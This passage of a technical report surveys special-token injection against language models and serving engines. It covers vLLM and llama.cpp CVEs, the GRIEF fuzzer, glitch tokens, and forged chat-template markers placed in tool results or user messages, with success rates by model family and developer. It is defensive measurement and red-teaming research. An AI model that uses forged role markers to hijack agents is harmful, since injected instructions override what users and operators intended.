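Hugging Face's splitting option would prevent a typed placeholder from getting the ID that the engine counts. Ding and colleagues report that approximately 0% of open models use this protection. According to a note in Chinese on one of their slides, serving engines can't start with the option enabled.

This isn't surprising, because the engines write placeholders as text. In vLLM, each model must define how to generate dummy text for a given number of images, and the engine processes this text together with matching dummy data. If the tokenizer split the placeholders in the dummy text, the software couldn't match them to the images, which may be why the engine doesn't start. The share would then be near zero more because model developers can't use the option than because they are careless.

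Ding and colleagues recommend sanitizing special tokens, which could mean removing them from user text or splitting only those that users typed. The engine should also compare the number of placeholders with the number of attachments before it calculates positions, and return an ordinary error if they differ. This check would still work if a client bypassed the tokenizer by sending token IDs directly. On its own, it would reject harmless questions about the placeholders, so an engine needs both measures.

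### Other flaws in token handling

Three more advisories concern tokens or tokenizers, but only one of them clearly involves special tokens in the input.

| Flaw | Affected software | What triggers it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-46560 | vLLM from 0.8.0, fixed in 0.8.5 | Many placeholder tokens | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-52566 | llama.cpp before build b5721 | Specially prepared text | 8.6 |
| CVE-2026-54234 | vLLM before 0.24.0 | Several valid requests that overlap | 7.5 |

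**Slow expansion of placeholders.** The April 2025 flaw is in vLLM's code for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal model. The code replaces each image or audio placeholder with a run of repeated tokens. According to GCVE (2025), it joins lists so inefficiently that the running time grows with the square of the input length.

Suppose that a message contains k placeholders, that each expands to m tokens, and that every replacement copies the whole expanded list so far. The program then copies this many tokens in total:

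m + 2m + … + km = m k(k + 1)/2

With m = 100, a message with 100 placeholders requires about 505,000 copies, and one with 1,000 placeholders requires about 50 million, or about 99 times as many. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* recommends calculating all the positions and lengths first, so that the program can build the list once.

The server keeps running while it does this work, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes wouldn't report anything. A better test doubles the number of placeholders several times and measures the processing time. If the time roughly quadruples at each step, the code has this kind of problem. The official record, MITRE's *vLLM phi4mm* (2025), lists the bug under inefficient regular expressions, although its description gives list concatenation as the cause, so anyone who counts flaws by category would put it in the wrong group.

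**A token ID beyond the vocabulary.** The 2026 flaw occurs in speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a large model by letting a small one draft several tokens ahead. The large model then accepts or rejects the drafts, and the engine samples a replacement for a rejected token. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026) traces what went wrong with a Qwen3 model whose valid token IDs run from 0 to 151,935:

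1. The sampler chose 151,936 as a replacement, one more than the highest valid ID.
2. The next step converted this number to −1, a value that vLLM also uses for padding.
3. The drafting code wrote −1 into the model's input as if it were a real token.
4. The graphics processor failed when the software later used that input.

The requests contained no invalid tokens and used only normal features, such as structured output, streaming and cancellation. The crash depended on how they overlapped, so sending special tokens would not have been enough to find this bug. It might help to check after every step that each token ID is within the vocabulary, ignoring padding, where −1 is legitimate. The person who reported the bug had confirmed it only on version 0.17.1, so the first vulnerable version is uncertain. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, the crash cuts off all clients until somebody restarts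 the worker.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a memory error in llama.cpp's tokenizer. The tokenizer mixes up signed and unsigned integers when it checks the number of tokens it is about to copy. Unlike unsigned integers, signed integers can be negative, and a very large count stored in one can become negative. A negative count passes any check for a maximum size, so the program then copies the tokens past the end of the memory reserved for them.

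In a 32-bit variable, this takes more than 2.1 billion tokens. If the variable is that size, llama.cpp's own test strings of 500 symbols could not have exposed the error. A tester could instead call the checking code with artificially large counts. The entry doesn't mention special tokens, though text made of them could presumably add to the count like any other text.

This bug has a higher score than the vLLM bugs because writing past the reserved memory may let an attacker read data or run code, while the vLLM bugs affect only availability. However, OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) rates it as a local attack that requires a user's participation, so a stranger can't exploit it just by sending a request over the network.

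### A fuzzer that found no leaks

Ding and colleagues also tested whether special tokens could do more than crash a server. They built a black-box fuzzer, with access only to the server's responses, to look for bugs that leak or manipulate other users' conversations. It found none, but the researchers caution that this was only a black-box test and that the question needs deeper study. The talk's abstract, which appears in Thinkst's *Token Injection* (2025), lists "inference manipulation" among the effects of the attack. Given the fuzzer's result, this probably refers to the sender's own conversation.

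The null result is weak evidence that engines isolate users from one another. To detect a leak, a fuzzer needs a second user with a known secret in an active conversation on the same server. On a cloud platform, the two users' requests may go to different machines. If the bug changes the second user's answer without revealing anything, the fuzzer also needs the correct answer for comparison. A black-box fuzzer can't tell whether one request came closer to a leak than another. By the rule of three, even a very long clean run would limit only the share of that fuzzer's requests that expose a leak it can detect.

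Bugs that let one user's request affect another's answer do exist in these engines. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, found several with a fuzzer called GRIEF. Its test input is a timed schedule of requests from several clients. The generator changes a schedule in three ways:

- It shifts the times at which requests arrive.
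- It adds, removes or changes events such as sending, cancelling and disconnecting.
- It joins parts of different schedules.

GRIEF monitors response times, memory use and the engine's cache of intermediate results to choose which schedules to develop further. For example, it can combine a schedule that fills the cache with one that puts it under pressure.

GRIEF's oracle has several stages because busy servers are noisy. The first stage looks for timeouts, stalls, severe delays and corrupted outputs. GRIEF then replays the suspicious schedule with random sampling turned off and compares the outputs. Let p be the first position at which they differ, y the original output, y′ the replayed one, and L the logarithm of a token's probability during the replay. GRIEF calculates

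Δ = L(y′ₚ) − L(yₚ)

If the original token is among the most probable candidates and Δ is below a threshold, GRIEF treats the difference as a near tie. For example, if the replay gives the two tokens probabilities of 50% and 45%, Δ is only about 0.1, and a rounding difference could have changed the choice. If the original token instead has a probability of 0.1%, Δ is about 6.2, and something in the server has probably gone wrong.

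GRIEF can also inspect the cache directly. It reports a problem found there only if the problem recurs in at least two thirds of the repeated runs.

Zhao and colleagues ran eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang, using a small Qwen2.5 model. The next table shows their results by type.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
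| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These rows add up to 13 bugs, but the paper's text gives 15. Both give 10 confirmed bugs, and two bugs have CVE numbers.

In one of the slowdowns, eight clients were sending ordinary requests to vLLM, and the first token of an answer normally arrived after about 12 milliseconds. Another client then sent one unusual but valid request at a time for 47 minutes. During this period, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, with a median delay of 18.8 seconds. The server did not crash or report any errors, and the delay returned to normal once the unusual requests stopped.

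GRIEF took about two minutes to find the crash in SGLang. The crash needed a schedule of 53 events that combined high memory use, prompts of different lengths, two add-on adapters for the model, and a burst of requests for one adapter. None of these conditions caused the crash alone. The server kept answering normally for a while after the damaging requests, so its log gave little indication of the cause.

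To study the corrupted state, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems and triggered one of the bugs with a request from another client. In one problem, the model should have added 24, 48 and 15 to get 87. It did this in all 10 trials when its request ran alone. When the other client's request triggered the bug, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 every time. An ordinary request running at the same time didn't have this effect.

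Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't support their description of one symptom of this bug as a wrong value copied from another request. When they replaced the text of the interfering request with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed the same, and the 63 is a sum of numbers from the user's own problem. The bug lets one client spoil another's answer, so manipulation between users is possible in these engines. There is no evidence that it reveals what the other client wrote, so Ding and colleagues' question about leaks remains open.

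GRIEF doesn't target special tokens. Its prompts are synthetic texts, some with a shared beginning so that the engine reuses cached results, and Zhao and colleagues limit the attacker to valid requests. But a tester could extend it by adding an image placeholder with no image attached to one request in a schedule and checking whether the answers to the other requests change. Because GRIEF controls the timing and can inspect the cache, this would be a much better way to find cases where one user's request affects another's than a black-box test.

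### Failures that leave the server running

A fuzzer that checks only for crashes also misses many ordinary bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs reported by December 2024 in five engines, including vLLM, llama.cpp and TensorRT-LLM. More than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output, a missing feature, slow responses or a hang.

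For a fuzzer that tests a running server, the relevant share of non-crash symptoms is higher, because the total includes failures while installing an engine or converting a model, which nearly always stop the program. Excluding those failures, 301 of 664 symptoms (45%) were not crashes. The share was 61% for the 41 bugs in processing input and output. These bugs are the closest to this report's subject, since they include 12 tokenization errors and nine problems with images or other multimodal input. Both percentages are probably too low, because people are more likely to notice and report a crash than a slightly wrong answer.

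Liu and colleagues examined 102 bugs with wrong output text and identified five signs that users had relied on:

- garbled characters (37 bugs);
- text that makes no sense (20);
- different answers where they should be identical (17);
- answers that are too short or never end (15);
- excessive repetition (13).

These signs aren't reliable in the response to the fuzzed message, because a healthy model may well give a strange answer to a string of special tokens. Testers can check for them more reliably by sending an ordinary request with a known answer, both during the test and just after it. They should turn off random sampling, record the time to the first token and compare the answer with one from a clean server. GRIEF's rule for near ties can then remove some false alarms.

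The ordinary request also shows whether the server still works. One of the scripts in the report on the out-of-vocabulary token includes such a request, which fails because the worker is already dead. When that happens in a fuzzing campaign, the tester should replay the recent requests with their original order and timing, because the cause may be several requests earlier, as the TensorRT-LLM and SGLang crashes show.

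## Comparing results across model families

Of the 24 models in Land and Bartolo's table, Jamba has the fewest tokens that failed their test, with six. That total evidently excludes Jamba's 1,542 untrained special tokens, because Land and Bartolo tested 1,280 tokens, which is 2% of 64,000, roughly the size of the vocabulary without those special tokens. Counting them as failures would raise Jamba's total to 1,548, or 2.4% of its vocabulary, a larger share than for any other model in the table.

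Both totals are defensible. The six are ordinary strings that somebody might type by accident, while the 1,542 matter only if their IDs can reach the model's input. A reader who sees only one total will think Jamba is either the cleanest model in the table or the worst.

### What to divide by

The next table lists special tokens for six model families. The sizes and named tokens for the first four come from splintr's documentation, and the Qwen and Gemma sizes come from Land and Bartolo. The last column comes from *Nameless Tokenization* by Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), who rendered test conversations with each model's chat template and counted the distinct special tokens in the output. A dash means none of the three sources gives a number.

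| Family | Vocabulary size | Named special tokens | Special tokens the template writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100,277 (GPT-4), 200,019 (GPT-4o) | 5, 2 | 7 (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 11 | 4 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 128,815 | 17 | – |
| Mistral, first three tokenizers | 32,000, 32,768, 131,072 | 3, 10, 10 | 12 (Ministral 3 8B) |
| Qwen | 151,646 (Qwen1.5) | – | 8 (Qwen3.8 27B) |
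| Gemma | 256,000 (first generation) | – | 13 (Gemma 4 31B) |

If a tokenizer mishandles the four markers in Llama 3.1's template, its failure rate is 100% measured against the template's markers, 36% against the named special tokens, 1.6% against the 256 special-token slots, and 0.003% against the vocabulary. For a study of forged turns, the template's markers are the right denominator. For a server that accepts token IDs from its users, all 256 slots matter, because a client can send any of them.

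GPT-4's public vocabulary has five special tokens, none of which is a role marker. Three are for fill-in-the-middle, and the other two mark the end of a document and the end of a prompt. A tester who tries all five may still not produce a change of speaker.

Sources can report different sizes for the same vocabulary. Splintr lists 100,277 for GPT-4 because the highest ID is 100,276, while Li and colleagues count 100,260 entries. Some vocabularies leave lower IDs unused, so the highest ID can overstate the number of entries. A model's embedding table can also have more rows than its tokenizer has entries, and Land and Bartolo suggest using the extra rows as examples of untrained tokens.

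### Seven models on three tokenizers

Li and colleagues tested seven models for glitch tokens, but four of the models use Llama 2's tokenizer or one that the study groups with it, two use GPT-4's, and one uses an older OpenAI tokenizer. For questions about which kinds of token fail, the study is therefore closer to three cases than to seven, which affects any average over the models. Tokens with characters outside the basic English set made up 37% to 46% of the glitch tokens in the four Llama-type models and only 6% to 13% in the three OpenAI models. The average is 27% if each model counts once and 20% if each tokenizer counts once.

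Models that share a tokenizer still differ in their training. Land and Bartolo tested 5,117 candidate tokens in each of two sizes of the first Gemma, and confirmed 3,161 bad tokens in the smaller model and 800 in the larger. For Cohere's Command R and its larger version, the counts were 306 and 75. Depending on the sizes compared, Gemma has between 2.6 and 42 times as many bad tokens as Command R, so a single number for either family would be misleading.

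Some model families also share vocabulary entries. Qwen and Llama 3 both extend GPT-4's vocabulary, and Llama 3 adds only about 28,000 entries. Land and Bartolo found many of the same under-trained tokens in models that share these entries. If OpenAI, Qwen and Llama models all fail on a shared token, that is weaker evidence of a general problem than failures in three models with unrelated vocabularies.

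Surveys of downloaded models have the same difficulty. Teams led by Zhan and Yang both looked for tokenizers in which Hugging Face's splitting option leaves some markers whole. Zhan's team found the problem in 49% of distinct configurations, which cover 64% of the models it examined. The 49% figure describes how often developers make the mistake, and the 64% figure is closer to how often a user will encounter it. Yang's team started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models, kept the 256 that had a chat template and a tokenizer it could load, and found the problem in 57% of those.

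Yang and colleagues also break their result down by developer:

| Developer | Tokenizers examined | Still forgeable with the splitting option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 85% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 82% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |

With the option off, which is the default, a marker could be forged through text in all 256. The percentages are accurate for the files examined, but the 59 Qwen tokenizers shouldn't be counted as 59 independent decisions, since many of these models probably ship copies of the same few files. The zeros for OpenAI and Google come from only a handful of releases and don't predict the result for the next one.

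### Templates, engines and access

A forged-marker test should normally use each model's own markers. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57% of the injections that Chang and colleagues wrapped in its own markers, but 0.2% of those wrapped in Qwen's. A fixed list of strings, like the one in Promptfoo's plugin, therefore favours families whose markers are missing from the list.

When each family is tested with its native markers, no two families receive the same string, so the tester must match markers by function. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which trains one model to imitate another from a different family, lets each model render the conversation with its own template and pairs special tokens by function. Copying IDs or rendered text between models can misplace the boundaries between roles or make a truncated answer look complete. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which studies how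 the role attached to a statement affects whether a model flags errors in it, records the exact opening and closing tags for every model so that readers can check them.

Some special-token functions have no counterpart in other model families. Yang and colleagues could forge a tool result only in Ministral 3 and Qwen3.8, because the other three templates they tested don't define a tool role. The average success rate for this attack was 33%, but the rate was 66% for Qwen and zero for Ministral.

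The serving engine can also make results differ. Engines convert typed markers to token IDs in different ways, and some placeholders crash one engine but not another. Zhan's and Yang's teams both avoided the conversion differences by sending token IDs directly, which bypassed the engine's tokenizer. Zhan's team also repeated its measurements on a second engine and found gaps in the same direction.

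Small numerical differences remain even with random sampling turned off, because the way an engine groups requests affects rounding. Yang and colleagues' results include a measure of this noise. One of their attacks uses no markers, so defences that only alter markers don't change its text and should all give the same success rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate varied between 97.3% and 98.0%, so a difference of half a point on that model could easily be noise.

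Other settings often vary by family too. Zhan and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 in a less precise number format than usual and gave Seed-OSS a longer output limit, so they compare conditions within each model and don't rank the families. A ranking would also have changed with the attacker's goal. Of their four main models, GLM-4.5 was the hardest to attack when the goal was direct harm and the second easiest when it was data theft.

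Hosted models are harder to compare because a service may filter out special tokens before the model receives them. *MetaBreak* (2025), a study of attacks on online services, had to account for this filtering. An open model may fail more often than a closed one because the tester could send token IDs only to the open one. A fair comparison uses only text inputs for both models and reports the open model's token-ID results separately.

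### Opposite results on the same model

Yang et al. and Zhan et al. both measured how much an attacker gains when forged markers keep their real IDs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhan et al. found a gain of 58 percentage points on direct harm, while Yang et al. found a gain of 0.3 points.

The two teams tested different attacks. Zhan's team put the forged turn in a tool result and counted a success when the model called the attacker's tool, while Yang's team put it in the user's message and counted a success when the answer contained a code string. Models are supposed to follow instructions in a user's message, and Llama followed 63% of the injections there even without markers. With markers split into ordinary tokens, it followed 99.7%, so real special-token IDs could raise the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

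Yang's team then added a warning to the system message to treat the user's message as data. For Llama, the gain from real IDs rose to 48 points, close to Zhan's result. The table gives the gain for all five models in percentage points. For the middle column, the researchers kept the original system message but reworded the injected instruction as a request for a verification code.

| Model | First instruction | Reworded instruction | First instruction, with the warning |
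|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 48.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 32.8 | −1.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2.0 | −1.0 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | −7.5 | −1.7 |
| Average | 7.2 | −1.2 | 26.5 |

Ministral alone accounts for nine tenths of the first average, and its gain disappears when the wording changes. The small gains also have different causes. With the warning, nearly every attack on Gemma failed, so real IDs added little, while gpt-oss was already so vulnerable that nearly every attack succeeded with or without them. A table of gains also needs to show the success rates, because the gains alone would make the most and least resistant models look alike.

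The results for the forged system turn are an even clearer reason not to average across model families. Splitting its markers raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 91% on Llama but lowered it from 100% to 71% on Qwen.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on comparing numbers that don't measure the same thing. The definition of failure matters as much for glitch tokens, where published totals for Llama 2 differ by a factor of 300.

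Judges can produce the same effect without any change to the test. If the true failure rate is π, a judge that catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers will report

q = sπ + f(1 − π)

If a model fails 3% of the time and two judges each catch 90% of its failures, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will report a failure rate of 3.7%, while one that wrongly flags 5% will report 7.6%. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A tester who has checked a sample by hand can estimate s, the share of failures the judge catches, and f, the share of good answers it wrongly flags. The tester can then correct the reported rate q to estimate the true rate, π = (q − f)/(s − f). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge in this way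 when the tester has to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

### How much a difference of 15 failures means

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 strings to each of two models. Model A fails on 30 and model B on 45. Is B really worse?

A 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula when failures are rare, gives a range of plausible failure rates. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of strings and z = 1.96, it is

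(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 2.1% to 4.3% for A and 3.4% to 6.0% for B. These intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so the tester should calculate an interval for the 1.5-point difference itself. If the two sets of strings were independent, that interval would run from −0.2 to 3.2 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

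All of this assumes 1,000 independent strings. Suppose instead that the tester took 20 special tokens and put each into 50 contexts. A token that fails in one context is likely to fail in others, and the tester estimates the correlation between two strings with the same token at ρ = 0.3. With k tokens and m contexts, the effective number of independent strings is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 64

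With 64 instead of 1,000, the interval is 0.8% to 10.5% for A and 1.5% to 12.6% for B, and the standard errors are about four times as large. This increase isn't extreme for the field. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software produces standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

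Adding contexts hardly increases the effective sample. With 100 contexts for each of the 20 tokens, the tester would run twice as many strings and get an effective sample of 65. No number of contexts can raise it above k/ρ, or about 67. Testing 200 tokens in five contexts each would take 1,000 strings, as before, but give an effective sample of about 455.

A tester often can't add tokens. In Yang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1's template inserted only four different special tokens. If someone tests all four, the choice of tokens adds no sampling error. It then makes sense to report a separate failure rate for each token, with uncertainty only about the contexts. The correction for clustering matters when someone wants to generalise to untested tokens.

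If both models received matching strings, the tester can compare their results string by string. Suppose that both models fail on 25 strings, only A fails on 5, and only B fails on 20. The 25 shared failures don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, the other 25 would split at least this unevenly about 0.4% of the time. Pairing the results also narrows the interval for the difference in failure rates to between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

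*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors whenever a report compares models. Special tokens from two families match only if they serve the same function in the same context, such as each family's marker for the end of a user's turn, followed by two line breaks. The paired comparison must exclude markers that only one family has.

The paired test still treats the 1,000 strings as independent. To correct this, the tester can subtract A's failures from B's for each token and analyse the 20 differences. Their total is 15 either way, but it matters how they are distributed:

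| Analysis | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sets of strings | 1.5 | −0.2 to 3.2 |
| Paired by string | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Paired by token, one extra failure on each of 15 tokens | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Paired by token, all 15 extra failures on one token | 1.5 | −1.6 to 4.6 |

If B fails slightly more often on 15 of the 20 tokens, it is probably worse at handling special tokens in general. If a single token causes the whole difference, B has one bug, and the developer needs to know which token it is. The interval for the single-token case is only rough, because one large value among 19 zeros is far from the bell-shaped data that the formula assumes. Another option is to repeatedly draw whole tokens at random and recalculate the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions in the same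 way, because different phrasings of one question aren't independent.

Comparing more families makes chance findings more likely. Six families form 15 pairs, so a simple correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by 15, giving 0.33%. The string-by-string result above, at 0.4%, would narrowly miss that threshold.

### What a comparable report states

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) calls for developers to include tokenization in adversarial tests and to keep track of tokenizer versions. Zhan and colleagues ask researchers who study forged templates to publish the token IDs along with the text. For fuzzing with special tokens, a report that others can compare with their own would need the following:

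| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Exact model version and number format, and whether the tester sent text or token IDs |
| Tokenizer and template | Version of every configuration file, and the template as actually rendered |
| Serving engine | Name, version, settings and number of repeated runs |
| Encoding policy | Whether the tokenizer matches all special tokens, none or a list, and which markers escape the setting |
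| Generator | The symbols, where the list came from, the separators, the string length and the random seed |
| Oracle | The reference tokenizer, threshold or judge, with the judge's error rates on answers checked by hand |
| Denominator | Numbers of tokens and strings tested, and what happened to reserved and unreachable entries |
| Results | Failures for each token, an interval that allows for clustering, and paired differences between models |

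Besides the version of each attack without markers, the design needs a repeat test of the same model as a second control, to show how much results can differ when nothing has changed.

Published work meets some items on this list. Splintr's documentation gives the number of cases and the commands, but the commands don't include a seed. Zhan and colleagues checked before each run that the texts matched byte for byte and that the token counts were equal where they should be. They accepted a gap as real only if it was statistically significant in every repeated run. Yang and colleagues plan to release the individual answers behind every number, which would let others redo the analysis for each test item.

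### Which models researchers have tested

Results also go out of date when a developer changes the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo took a list of suspicious tokens from the tokenizer that Anthropic had published for Claude 2. Some of them caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to work on Claude 3, which apparently uses a different tokenizer. The five studies discussed in this section cover these generations:

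| Study | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3, Qwen1.5, first-generation Gemma, Command R; GPT-4o and Claude 3 through text only |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3, gpt-oss, Llama 4, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, Grok-3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Ministral 3, gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 |

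None of the five studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. None ran behavioral tests on DeepSeek's models either, although Yang and colleagues examined 18 DeepSeek tokenizers.

The evidence is most current for tokenizers, because anyone can download a new open model's files and check them without running the model. Yang and colleagues' survey shows that users can still forge markers in text under the default setting in recent open models. Researchers have to measure how strongly those markers affect a model's behavior again for each generation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are from the same generation and use the same markers, but Zhan and colleagues found that real IDs added 8 points to the attack's success on the smaller model and 18 on the larger.
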